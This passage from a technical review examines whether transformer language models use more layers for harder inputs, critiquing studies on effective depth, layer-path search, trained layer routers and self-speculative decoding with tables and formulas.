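Hu and colleagues extended the comparison to three versions of Qwen2.5 at four sizes: base models, instruction-tuned models, and long-reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They used HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 as tasks of increasing difficulty. For each combination, they estimated the effective depth, the layer at which a model stops building new results and starts refining its prediction, in three ways:

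- the layer at which the cosine between update and vector changes from negative to positive
- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer at which the five most probable tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

Each cell gives the layer for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, in that order, counting from 0:

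| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base (Math) | 28 | 16, 16, 16 | 20, 22, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
| 1.5B instruction-tuned | 28 | 16, 20, 19 | 21, 22, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
| 1.5B long-reasoning | 28 | 17, 16, 17 | 20, 1, 24 | 23, 23, 24 |
| 7B base (Math) | 28 | 16, 11, 16 | 23, 23, 23 | 24, 24, 24 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 28 | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 | 26, 26, 26 |
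| 7B long-reasoning | 28 | 16, 16, 16 | 24, 24, 24 | 25, 25, 24 |
| 14B base | 48 | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 48 | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| 14B long-reasoning | 48 | 26, 30, 30 | 40, 39, 41 | 44, 44, 44 |
| 32B base | 64 | 43, 46, 46 | 60, 57, 59 | 61, 59, 60 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 64 | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 | 61, 60, 60 |
| 32B long-reasoning | 64 | 42, 42, 46 | 58, 55, 57 | 61, 58, 58 |

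Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth doesn't depend on difficulty, but by the cosine measure this is only roughly true. In all four instruction-tuned models, the cosine changes sign three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. On AIME24, whose problems are much harder than GSM8K's, it changes sign one to three layers earlier than on GSM8K. The difference between HellaSwag and GSM8K may therefore come from the kind of text, everyday prose versus mathematics, rather than from difficulty.

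The lens measures are less informative, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they are somewhat unstable. One cell of the table puts the effective depth of the 1.5B long-reasoning model at layer 1, compared with 20 and 24 on the other two tasks, probably because the KL divergence spiked at the start and fell below half its maximum almost at once. The overlap measure already puts the effective depth of the 7B instruction-tuned model at layer 26, and the last layer is 27, so a harder task could hardly push it later. In Curth and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 is also the family whose answers become readable latest, so these high values may partly show that the output matrix can't yet decode the vectors.

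The comparison of training methods is more reliable. The long-reasoning models are derived from the base models, and they don't show a consistently greater effective depth at any of the four sizes. Long-reasoning training therefore seems to improve answers by letting the model write more steps, not by making it use more layers for each token. This agrees with the finding that distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of a model need the same critical layers for mathematics as the base version. Only the two larger sizes allow a clean comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, because the "base" models at 1.5B and 7B are Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics. At the larger sizes, base and instruction-tuned models differ by at most three layers on any measure.

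Estimates of how many layers a model uses vary much more with the measure than with the task. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, effective depth is 64–75% of total depth by cosine, 93% by KL divergence and 96% by overlap. By the norm rule, the model used about 30% of its layers on MMLU.

Another measure called "effective depth" gives even lower figures. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compare the vectors at every pair of layers over 10,000 texts and convert the average similarity into a number between 1 and $L$. Most models with at least 7 billion parameters score below 2, even though they have 32 to 64 layers. This doesn't mean that they use only two layers. Suppose every layer adds an equally large and completely unrelated update. The vectors after layers $l$ and $m$, with $l < m$, then share their first $l$ updates, and on this measure their similarity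 is $l/m$. Summing over all pairs gives

$$D = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{m=2}^{L}\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}\frac{l}{m}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is below 2 at any depth. Real models mostly score 20–44% lower still, and Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to updates that resemble one another. They explicitly warn against reading it as unused depth.

### Larger models and extra layers

Hu and colleagues found that in larger models, the number of effective layers, by the cosine measure, grows roughly in proportion to the total. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen2.5-14B from those of the 1.5B model, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one.

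*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* reports a less favourable trend in models that differ only in their number of layers. It counts a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raises the prediction loss by more than 10%. The share of effective layers falls with depth, from all 12 in the shallowest model to 13 of 16, 15 of 24 and 18 of 32 in the deeper ones. The results may differ from Qwen's because the larger Qwen models are also wider, or because the two measures capture different things.

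*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model could use extra layers. Each layer could build on the results of earlier ones, the layers could follow a smooth path in smaller steps, or many similar layers could average out one another's errors. An extra reasoning step should clearly require extra layers only in the first case. The stretched pattern fits the other two better.

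### Family stories with a known number of steps

Curth and colleagues designed a task that gives more control over difficulty. Their prompts are short family stories such as "Anna has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister called Clara. Therefore, Clara is Anna's", and the model has to continue with "daughter". This example has two hops, and the test stories have up to ten, with 100 stories of each length. All 14 possible answers are single tokens, so the model has to combine the relations before it predicts the answer, without writing out any steps.

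One study applied the logit lens at the final token of the prompt. In Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for all lengths. The smaller models were poor at the task, so they may have had no solution that could use more layers for longer stories. The accuracy curves seem to include stories that the model ultimately gets wrong, and restricting them to correctly answered stories would make the comparison cleaner.

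Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to follow information through the model. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's prediction changed, for instance from "brother" to "uncle". They then ran the changed story with one vector copied in from the original and measured how far the original prediction came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

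Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. A score of 0 means the copied vector made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the original prediction.

Copying the vector at the changed word works only while the information is still there, and copying the vector at the final token works only after the information has arrived. In longer stories, the information left the changed word at earlier layers, and on average it also began to arrive at the final token earlier. The models thus seem to use more layers for long stories by starting earlier, not by finishing later. If so, the best exit layer might hardly change with difficulty even though the model does adapt. The evidence is limited, however, because each setting used at most 30 stories, and in a second set with more varied relations, the information again left the changed word earlier but did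 not reach the final token earlier.

Longer chains also make the prompts longer, which could affect how information moves even if the reasoning were no harder. Adding irrelevant sentences to the short stories until they are as long as the others would test this.

The prompts also omit the chat format that instruction-tuned and reasoning models were trained on. Phi-4-reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. Its late layers may have been responding to the unfamiliar format more than to the story.

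### What fine-tuning on the task changes

Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories to see whether models can learn to adapt. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA to train small additions to the weight matrices in the attention sublayers only.

| | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen stories of up to ten hops | solved | solved |
| Stories of 11–15 hops | still solved | worse |
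| Lens shows answers to harder stories later | no | yes, mainly in larger models |
| Patching shows more layers in use for longer stories | yes | yes, and more layers overall |
| Perplexity of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text (14.2 before) | 14.5 | over 1,000 |

Transformers can learn to use more layers for harder inputs, but this is clearest in models that can no longer write ordinary text, so these results don't show that a working instruction-tuned model does the same. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model needs some of its layers for general language, which leaves fewer for the stories. They also suggest that the fully fine-tuned models failed on longer stories because they had no spare layers. Overfitting is another possible explanation for that failure, since full fine-tuning changed every weight and repeated the same 1,000 examples 20 times.

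Csordás and colleagues got a weaker result when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. Late layers appeared to matter more afterwards, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer, and they dismiss the change as superficial. However, Curth and colleagues examined the last token before the answer with the lens, so the two results may be closer than the conclusions suggest.

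### What an average over answer tokens can hide

Curth and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed adaptation because they averaged over many tokens. In Kaplan's arithmetic tests, only about five of the roughly 200 tokens in an answer contained the result. If those five needed six more layers on a hard problem and the others needed no more than before, the average would move by only 0.15 layers:

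$$\frac{5 \times 6 + 195 \times 0}{200} = 0.15$$

Hu and colleagues' table has results only for whole layers, so it couldn't show such a shift. The depth score would also miss it, because it takes the largest effect instead of an average.

Written reasoning flattens the average further. When a model solves a competition problem in 50 short steps, each step can use the results already written, so no single token has to combine them all. Harder problems then take more tokens, but not necessarily more layers per token. A model with a flat average on AIME24 might therefore still use more layers if it had to answer at once.

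An average can also make a model seem to adapt when it doesn't. Function words become readable at earlier layers than content words, so an answer with more function words than another will look shallower even if the model treats each kind of word the same in both.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts "deep-thinking" tokens instead of averaging depth. A token is deep-thinking if its logit-lens distribution first comes close to the final one in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Depth varied a lot within one example answer from gpt-oss-120b, where predictions for common words and formatting settled early and those for numbers after an equals sign settled late.

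They then sampled 25 responses per question from several reasoning models and sorted the responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens. The correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and test. Each correlation uses only five points, so any one could easily be high by chance, but 30 of the 32 were positive.

This correlation is not evidence that harder questions use more layers. The groups mix responses to different questions, and models answer hard questions correctly less often, so if hard questions produced more deep-thinking tokens, that alone would lower the correlation. A high share of these tokens may instead mark responses that contain more calculation and less filler. The result also depends on how close the two distributions have to be. Under a stricter requirement, more tokens count as deep, and the correlation was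 weaker in the one case that Chen and colleagues examined.

### Can training make models use more of their depth?

Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic to test whether a transformer's design fixes how it uses depth. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, which applies a shared group of layers repeatedly, and trained each either to predict only the answer or to predict the question as well. In the few examples they examined, both used more layers when trained to predict only answers, and MoEUT used more than the standard transformer even when both also had to predict questions. In all these models, unlike the large pretrained ones, later steps of a calculation also used deeper layers, so the standard design doesn't prevent a transformer from adapting its depth to the input.

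Using more depth didn't guarantee better answers. On calculations longer than those in training, the shared-layer model scored 63% and the standard model 48% when both were trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict the questions as well, the shared-layer model scored 36% and the standard model 41%.

Adding layers to a model during training also makes it use its later layers more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compares a normally trained 24-layer model with two that started shallow and gained four layers at a time. The growing methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, insert copies of middle layers and continue training. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, tuned-lens accuracy in the normal model was close to its final level by layer 18, while in the grown models it kept rising to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth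 scores on MATH and MQuAKE.

| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Held-out text loss | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal training | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 |
| normal, with scaled normalisation | 1.97 | 11.00 | 44.38 |

The grown models reason better at the same text loss, which suggests that the extra depth helps. But in the last row, the model with scaled normalisation had a lower depth score than the normal one and still beat MIDAS on the simple reasoning tasks, which complicates this explanation. A higher depth score on every problem also means only that more of the work happens in later layers, not that the model uses more layers for harder problems.

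Changing the residual connections has a larger effect. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each and applied the skip formula of Csordás and colleagues to the last three quarters of the layers. In a standard 32-layer model, about 1% of the scores exceeded 0.45. The share was 7% in a design with several parallel residual streams and 16% in one where each layer can draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers. When the same number of parameters went into 32 narrower layers instead of 16 wider ones, these two designs improved and the standard one got slightly worse. The standard residual connection is therefore part of the reason late layers are weak. These tests show how much models use their late layers in general and don't compare easy inputs with hard ones.

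### Where the disagreement comes from

The choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement, because Llama 3.1 8B produced both results. Its depth score stayed flat on MATH and MQuAKE, but its lens readings on the family stories came at later layers for longer chains.

The choice of measure explains a good part of the difference in results. Curth and colleagues calculated the relative contributions and cosines for their own family stories. In the pretrained models, the differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent, even though the lens and patching had shown differences on the same task. Hu and colleagues would therefore probably have found little adaptation on the family stories too. But this replication also counts against averaging as the full explanation, because the slightly larger contributions for longer chains appeared in the average over all tokens and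 not at the final token alone, where averaging can't hide anything. Measures based on the size and direction of updates may be too coarse to detect the adaptation.

The choice of task also matters. HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 differ in subject, style and answer length as well as difficulty, so even a real difference between them would be hard to attribute to difficulty. MQuAKE questions, like the family stories, have a known number of hops, but Csordás and colleagues measured only effects on later tokens for them. Nobody has yet measured how much each late layer contributes to the current prediction as the number of hops grows.

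The largest gap in the evidence concerns instruction-tuned models in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues tested them with coarse measures, and Curth and colleagues tested them without their chat format. A better experiment would give an instruction-tuned model stories about families in its usual chat format, pad the stories to the same length, and keep only those it answers correctly. Skipping each layer in turn, only at the final token, would then show whether the answer to a ten-hop story depends on later layers than the answer to a two-hop one.

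## What do trained routers and searched layer paths show?

Other experiments change which layers run for each input, rather than measuring how a model uses its full stack. Some researchers search for a path through the layers that leads to the right answer, and others train a router to choose the layers. In a related technique, the model drafts text while skipping some layers, then checks the draft using all of them.

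### Searching for a path through the layers

In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) choose which layers of a frozen model to skip or repeat for each question. They call the resulting path a chain of layers. In a four-layer model, for example, the path 0, 1, 1, 3 runs layer 1 twice and skips layer 2.

Skipping alone allows more than four billion paths through a 32-layer model, so nobody can try them all. Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of options and spends more tries on the promising branches. The root of the tree is the normal path. Each branch changes the path by skipping up to four layers in a row, or by repeating a block of up to four layers as many as four times. The program then runs the model along the new path, gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct, and updates the record of every branch that led there. It does this 200 times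 per question, usually following the branch with the highest score:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(P) = \frac{Q(P)}{v(P)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v(P)}} - \lambda\,\frac{|P|}{N}$$

Here $Q(P)$ is the total reward of path $P$, $v(P)$ is the number of visits to it, $V$ is the number of simulations, $|P|$ is the number of layers in the path, and $N$ is the number of layers in the model. The first term favours paths that have given right answers, the second favours paths with few visits, and the third penalises longer paths.

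Li and colleagues set the length penalty $\lambda$ to 5.0. The average reward can't exceed 1, so skipping a fifth of the layers raises a path's score as much as being right every time. With equal visits, a 24-layer path that is always wrong scores higher than a 32-layer path that is always right. The search therefore mostly tries short paths, which should affect how we read its findings about length.

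### Results by model and difficulty

The tests cover base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models and of OLMoE, a model whose layers each run only some of their MLPs for a given token. Li and colleagues drew 500 questions each from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice science exams, and from each of the five difficulty levels of DART-Math. Each cell gives accuracy on the normal path and then after the search:

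| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | DART-Math, easiest | DART-Math, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B base | 27.8 → 95.8 | 20.8 → 98.2 | 7.0 → 63.6 | 1.4 → 25.6 |
| Llama 3B instruction-tuned | 39.8 → 95.8 | 37.4 → 98.2 | 13.0 → 81.0 | 14.4 → 44.0 |
| Llama 8B base | 45.6 → 95.8 | 42.6 → 98.2 | 13.4 → 79.8 | 0.8 → 29.2 |
| Llama 8B instruction-tuned | 76.0 → 95.8 | 69.0 → 98.2 | 10.0 → 84.2 | 12.4 → 47.8 |
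| OLMoE base | 24.8 → 95.8 | 21.4 → 97.4 | 12.6 → 57.6 | 1.8 → 16.8 |
| OLMoE instruction-tuned | 53.2 → 95.8 | 41.6 → 98.0 | 14.8 → 63.8 | 0.6 → 22.0 |

These gains require both skipping and repeating layers. With skipping alone, the instruction-tuned 8B model rose only from 12.4% to 13.4% on the hardest mathematics, and with repetition alone it reached 21.6%. The instruction-tuned 3B model fell from 14.4% to 13.2% with skipping alone. A search that starts from the normal path and keeps the best result shouldn't score below that path, so the two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the model sampled its answers.

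For more than 75% of the questions that a model already answered correctly, the search found a shorter path that was also correct. It also corrected more than 60% of the wrong answers, using paths that were on average shorter still. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the full stack "overthinks", but the correcting paths would tend to be shorter even if it didn't. A path close to the normal one usually gives the normal answer, so many nearly full-length paths preserve a right answer, while correcting a wrong one takes a larger change. Because the penalty favours short paths, that larger change tends to shorten the path.

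### Layers kept and skipped

The searched paths almost always kept the earliest layers. The skip rate rose through the middle of the stack and fell towards the end, most clearly in the small base models. This pattern agrees with the results of experiments that delete the same layers for every input.

Li and colleagues' results also show nearly uniform layer usage in both the 3B and 8B models. The entropy of layer usage was 3.33 in the 3B models, which have 28 layers, and 3.46 in the 8B models, which have 32. Using all layers equally often would give $\ln 28 = 3.33$ and $\ln 32 = 3.47$. At both sizes, the most-used layer had about 12% more than an equal share. Li and colleagues conclude from the entropy figures that larger models spread their computation more evenly, but the figures don't show this, because the maximum entropy is also higher in a model with more layers.

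Base models had shorter valid paths than their instruction-tuned versions. Li and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes more layers relevant, which would fit the instruction-tuned Dream-7B's lower tolerance for skipping. But the base models also answered fewer questions correctly to begin with, and some scored close to chance on ARC. If a right answer is mostly luck, a short path is as likely to produce it as a long one, and the length penalty then favours the short one. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both versions reliably answer correctly at full depth.

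### What a search that knows the answer can prove

Each valid path shows that some sequence of the model's own layers, with unchanged weights, gives the right answer to that question. The skipped layers may still be useful on the normal path, and the same path may fail on a reworded question.

The program tries up to 200 paths and checks each against the correct answer, so it could find a correct answer by chance. On a question with four options, 20 independent random guesses would include the right answer 99.7% of the time, since $1 - 0.75^{20} = 0.997$, and 11 would include it 95.8% of the time. The paths aren't independent, because similar paths tend to give the same answer. With skipping alone, the 3B base model reached 75.4% on ARC-Easy, about what five independent guesses would achieve. But 200 paths that combine skipping and repetition could easily produce as much variety as 11 independent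 guesses.

The scores also seem to reflect a shared upper limit more than the models' knowledge. All six models reach exactly 95.80% on ARC-Easy, or 479 of 500 questions, although their normal scores range from 24.8% to 76.0%. If the search were revealing each model's knowledge, the stronger models should score higher. The four Llama models also tie on ARC-Challenge, where they score higher than on ARC-Easy even though the questions are harder. The limit probably comes from the questions or the scoring. For example, a scoring program that accepts only letters would reject every answer to a question with numbered options. Checking whether all six models missed the same 21 questions would be an easy way to test this explanation.

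Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the gain on ARC. One way to test this would be to reward the search when it reaches a particular wrong option. If it reached that option about as often as the right one, finding the right one would be no evidence of what the model knows.

The mathematics results are harder to attribute to chance, because the model has to produce the answer itself and a damaged model rarely writes the correct number by accident. But over 200 tries, even a small chance per path can add up. If each path had an independent 0.3% chance of being right, 45% of problems would have at least one valid path, and with a 1% chance, 87% would. The instruction-tuned 3B model reached 44.0% on the hardest problems and 81.0% on the easiest. A per-path chance of this size is plausible when the answer is a small whole number and much less so when it is an unusual fraction, so reporting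 the gains by type of answer would help.

Part of the gain may have come from paths that mainly got the model to state its answer in a form the scoring program could read. Both instruction-tuned Llama models started with low scores, and they did slightly worse on the easiest problems than on the hardest, which is odd if the test measures mathematical ability. After the search, they solved the easiest problems most often.

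In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues use the term "multiple-comparisons trap" for choosing the best of many paths after seeing the answers. They ran a similar search on a multiple-choice version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. When they reordered the answer options, two thirds of the paths the search had found valid no longer gave the right answer.

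### Choosing a path without knowing the answer

A method that selects the path before seeing the answer can't benefit from this kind of luck. In a follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used paths from the search to train a small network to predict a path from the question, then tested it on new problems.

In the follow-up, searching for a layer path with the correct answer known raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on DART-Math by 32 to 47 points, depending on the level. Predicting the path gave an average accuracy of only 35.1%, compared with 33.0% for the full model choosing its most probable token at each step. The two tests use different problems, but the gap between the gains is too large for that to matter much. Most of the paths found by search may have reached the right answer by luck, or good paths may exist but be hard to recognise from the question.

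Li and colleagues also let the predictor propose five paths and counted a problem as solved if any of them worked. This solved 51.2% of problems, compared with 43.8% for five answers sampled from the full model. With the same number of tries, changing the path seems to produce more useful variety than random sampling. The original search would also need to be compared with 200 answers sampled from the full model.

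The predicted paths were also hardly shorter than the normal one. In a 24-layer Qwen model, they averaged 23.3 layers on the easiest problems and 23.8 on the hardest, counting repeats. Li and colleagues report that the model took 17% less time on the easiest problems, but running 0.7 fewer layers accounts for only about 9 of the 62 milliseconds saved, so the rest must have another cause.

Štefánik and colleagues chose one path for a whole task instead. They scored each candidate path by the average probability it gave to the correct answers of a few solved examples, then used the best one on new questions. On MMLU, the chosen path beat the normal one in two of seven models and did worse in five, by up to 13 points. The method worked much better on ARC-AGI, where guessing would give 20%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on 177 new tasks rose from 27.1% to 42.9%, and to 54.0% when several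 selected paths voted.

Luck can't explain this gain, because the selection never used the answers to the test questions. The helpful paths mostly added an extra pass through a short block of early or middle layers, so they provide good evidence that some models benefit from repeating layers, but little evidence about which layers a task can do without.

Other systems also learn their paths from search results. *Dr.LLM* (2025) trains a router at each layer to skip, run or repeat that layer, using about 4,000 examples with paths found by search. *MACRO* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) learns one policy per task and reports accuracy 7.2% higher than Dr.LLM's. These gains may not transfer well to new settings. When Štefánik and colleagues retrained Dr.LLM's routers on 490 MMLU questions, accuracy fell by 15 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6 on Qwen3-8B.

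### FlexiDepth: more layers for open-ended text

Most trained routers aim to save computation, so they learn only when to skip. *Adaptive Inference in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) presents FlexiDepth and applies it to the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original weights stay frozen. In each of the last 16 layers, a router sends a token either through the layer or through an adapter, a small network trained to take its place. Training balances the usual prediction loss against a penalty on the number of layers kept.

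Luo and colleagues counted the layers per token on lists of 5 to 10 two-digit numbers and on paragraphs from news articles. The first 16 layers always run, so the table also shows what share of the other 16 the model used:

| Task | Layers per token | Share of the 16 optional layers | Standard deviation, in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a list of numbers | 20.1 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Adding the numbers | 22.5 | 41% | 3.8 |
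| Multiplying the numbers | 23.9 | 49% | 4.6 |
| Copying a paragraph | 22.0 | 38% | 2.5 |
| Summarising it in one sentence | 28.7 | 79% | 4.3 |
| Continuing it | 30.3 | 89% | 3.5 |

The router seems to use more layers when more next tokens are plausible. Within each group, copying uses the fewest layers, and the prompt almost fixes each copied token. Continuing a news story, which can go many ways, used over six more layers than multiplying up to ten two-digit numbers, where each digit has only a few alternatives. Difficulty could also explain the copying result, but it fits the multiplication result poorly, because an 8-billion-parameter model would probably get that task wrong without showing its work. The router may also skip layers on digits that the model gets wrong anyway. Reporting accuracy next to each usage figure would show whether the skipped layers mattered.

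The savings are small on ordinary requests. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) tested FlexiDepth on 1,000 requests from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and found that 89% of the layers ran. Because routing itself takes time, generation was 1.9% slower than with every layer forced to run. Some answers were also repetitive, including one on wrapping a present that repeated the taping and cutting steps.

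FlexiDepth did much worse on mathematics in the follow-up by Li and colleagues. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it solved between 0% and 2% of DART-Math problems on the first try, while the unmodified model solved 26–51%. This shows that a router can skip layers that a task needs. It doesn't show that FlexiDepth's usage figures are wrong, because they come from a different model.

### LayerRoute: the same nine layers in ten runs

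Sikdar (2026) reports in *LayerRoute* that the same nine middle layers of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, layers 8 to 16, became "skip-eligible" in ten training runs from different random starting points. This consistency suggests that the router's choice reflects something about the model.

LayerRoute averages the vectors entering layer $i$ over the whole sequence and computes a gate value from the average $\bar h_i$:

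$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_i \cdot \bar h_i + b_i)}}$$

The layer runs if $\sigma_i$ is above 0.5. Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the offset $b_i$ and LoRA additions to the attention sublayers, and penalises high gate values. In every run, Sikdar started $b_i$ at −1 for layers 8 to 16 and at +1 for the others. These offsets alone give gate values of 0.269 and 0.731. After training, the reported average gate values were 0.273 and 0.727.

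The ten runs therefore agree mainly because they all started with the same nine layers marked for skipping. Training could hardly have changed which layers were marked. The optimiser normally moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate at each step, so with the settings used, an offset could move by roughly 0.3 over the 3,000 steps, but it would have to move by more than 1 to change sign. Starting other groups of layers at −1, such as layers 3 to 11, would test whether the middle layers are special.

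The nine layers also ran most of the time. Sikdar checked whether the router responds to its input by comparing its decisions with those the offset alone would produce. In these layers, the input reversed the decision for a median of 93% of samples. The offset alone would skip the layer, so a reversal means that the layer ran. If each of the nine layers ran for 93% of samples, the model would skip only about 0.6 of its 24 layers on average, which fits the speedup of 1.04×.

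It is still unclear what the router responds to. The first version of Sikdar's paper, from June 2026, reported that the router skipped 15.25% of the computation on calls to software tools and 2.34% on planning steps. In the same paper, when all the offsets started at +1, it skipped more on planning steps than on tool calls. Sikdar later withdrew the claimed difference because repeated runs didn't reproduce it.

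### What training adds

When a router is trained alongside adapters or new weights, its results describe the changed model rather than the original. In *LayerRoute*, with the trained LoRA additions in place, perplexity on tool calls was higher when all the layers ran (4.75) than when the router skipped some (3.45). The additions had learned to work with layers missing, so this result doesn't show that the skipped layers were harmful in the original Qwen model.

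Changing a model's weights can also change which sublayers the router runs. SkipGPT, another routing method, first trains a router to run about 80% of the attention and MLP sublayers, then freezes it and trains LoRA additions. In *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing*, the router ran 80.75% of the sublayers without the additions and 97.44% with them. The router's weights were the same in both cases, but the additions had changed the vectors it received.

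Adapters raise a different problem, because an adapter may perform some of the computation of the layer it replaces. *SafeDepth* (2026) explicitly trains each adapter to reproduce the full layer's output. If the model still performs well, a component that uses less compute can approximate the layer for those tokens, but the layer's contribution may still be necessary. Luo and colleagues note that FlexiDepth wouldn't need adapters if the whole model were retrained, which suggests that the frozen model needs something in place of the skipped layers.

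Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, retrain the whole model. Their method, GateSkip, multiplies each entry of a sublayer's output $o_l$ by a trained gate between 0 and 1 before adding it to the residual stream:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + o_l \odot \sigma(W_l h_l + b_l)$$

A penalty pushes the gates towards zero, so they should stay open only where the output helps prediction. When the model runs, each layer ranks the tokens by their average gate value and processes a fixed share of them, such as the top 85%. The experimenter sets how much of the model runs, and the gates determine only which tokens each layer processes. Gate values were higher for the first token and punctuation in early layers, where massive activations also tend to occur on these tokens, and for words that carry meaning in deeper layers.

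Laitenberger and colleagues report that GateSkip saves up to 15% of computation while keeping over 90% of accuracy. On two tests with written answers, Llama-3.2-1B with gates scored 23.5% with no skipping and 22.1% with 15% skipped, so it kept 94% of its accuracy. But the same model without gates scored 31.0%. The gated model with 15% skipped kept only 71% of that accuracy, and most of the loss came from adding and training the gates.

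With the original weights frozen and only the gates trained, accuracy was 14.9% without skipping and 12.7% with 15% skipped. In a matching run that trained all the weights, it was 26.8% and 23.2%. Skipping reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in both runs, so most of the accuracy loss from freezing the weights was present even without skipping.

With GateSkip, the instruction-tuned 3B model's average on written answers rose from 36.5% to 49.0%, and it stayed there when 20% of the computation was skipped. The whole gain was present without skipping, so it probably came from fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same kinds of questions. The score on multiple-choice tests fell from 46.3% to 36.7%, also without skipping. Isolating the effect of skipping would require comparing GateSkip with a model that had the same fine-tuning but no gates.

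### Learning to skip from the start

In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) trained 12-layer models from scratch, which avoided the problem of altering an existing model. They expected easy tokens to need fewer middle layers, because those layers had been the most redundant in experiments on pretrained models. A gate in the first half of the model can send a token past a central block of layers. If the gate closes earlier, the token skips a larger block, and other tokens can't attend to it within that block.

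The models learned to keep nearly all the gates open unless they were trained with a penalty. The penalty made them skip more, but they predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers and the same estimated computation. The comparison favored the gated models because it assumed that every closed gate saved all the computation it could, while the actual program saved less.

The result applies to small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and hiding skipped tokens from attention may have hurt them. Still, it's a reason for caution about inferring adaptive depth from redundancy. A trained model may tolerate losing a middle layer for most tokens even if no group of easy tokens never needed that layer. The result also comes from a comparison with a shallower model trained with equal computation, which experiments on pretrained models usually lack.

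### Drafts that the full model checks

Self-speculative decoding drafts and checks tokens as *LayerSkip* does, but the draft can skip layers anywhere in the stack instead of only the last ones. If the full model samples its tokens instead of always picking the most probable one, it accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the full model and $q$ is its probability under the draft. A correction after each rejection keeps the output distribution the same as the full model's.

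The acceptance rate $\alpha$ is the chance that a drafted token passes the check. If this chance is the same for every token, a round with $\gamma$ drafted tokens produces on average

$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^\gamma = \frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens, including the one that the full model adds. With four drafted tokens, this is 4.1 at an acceptance rate of 90% and 2.3 at 60%.

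The acceptance rate measures how well the shortened model agrees with the full one over a few tokens. After each mismatch, drafting restarts from text the full model has verified, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean the shortened model could write the answer alone.

The share of skipped layers can also be a design choice. In *ConfLayers*, Amer, Das and Kurdahi (2026) read a prediction after each layer and skip the layers whose confidence is low compared with their neighbours'. They adjust the cutoff for each model so that the draft skips 40–60% of the layers, the range that gave the best results.

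### Which layers KnapSpec skips

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KnapSpec*, choose attention and MLP sublayers separately. Every 64 or 128 steps, their program looks for the set of sublayers that should produce the most accepted tokens per second. It estimates agreement from the cosine similarity between the draft's vectors and the full model's. They prove that two final vectors $x$ and $x'$ of equal length give the same top token if

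$$\cos(x, x') \ge 1 - \frac{\xi^2}{2\,\lVert x\rVert_2^2\,D^2}$$

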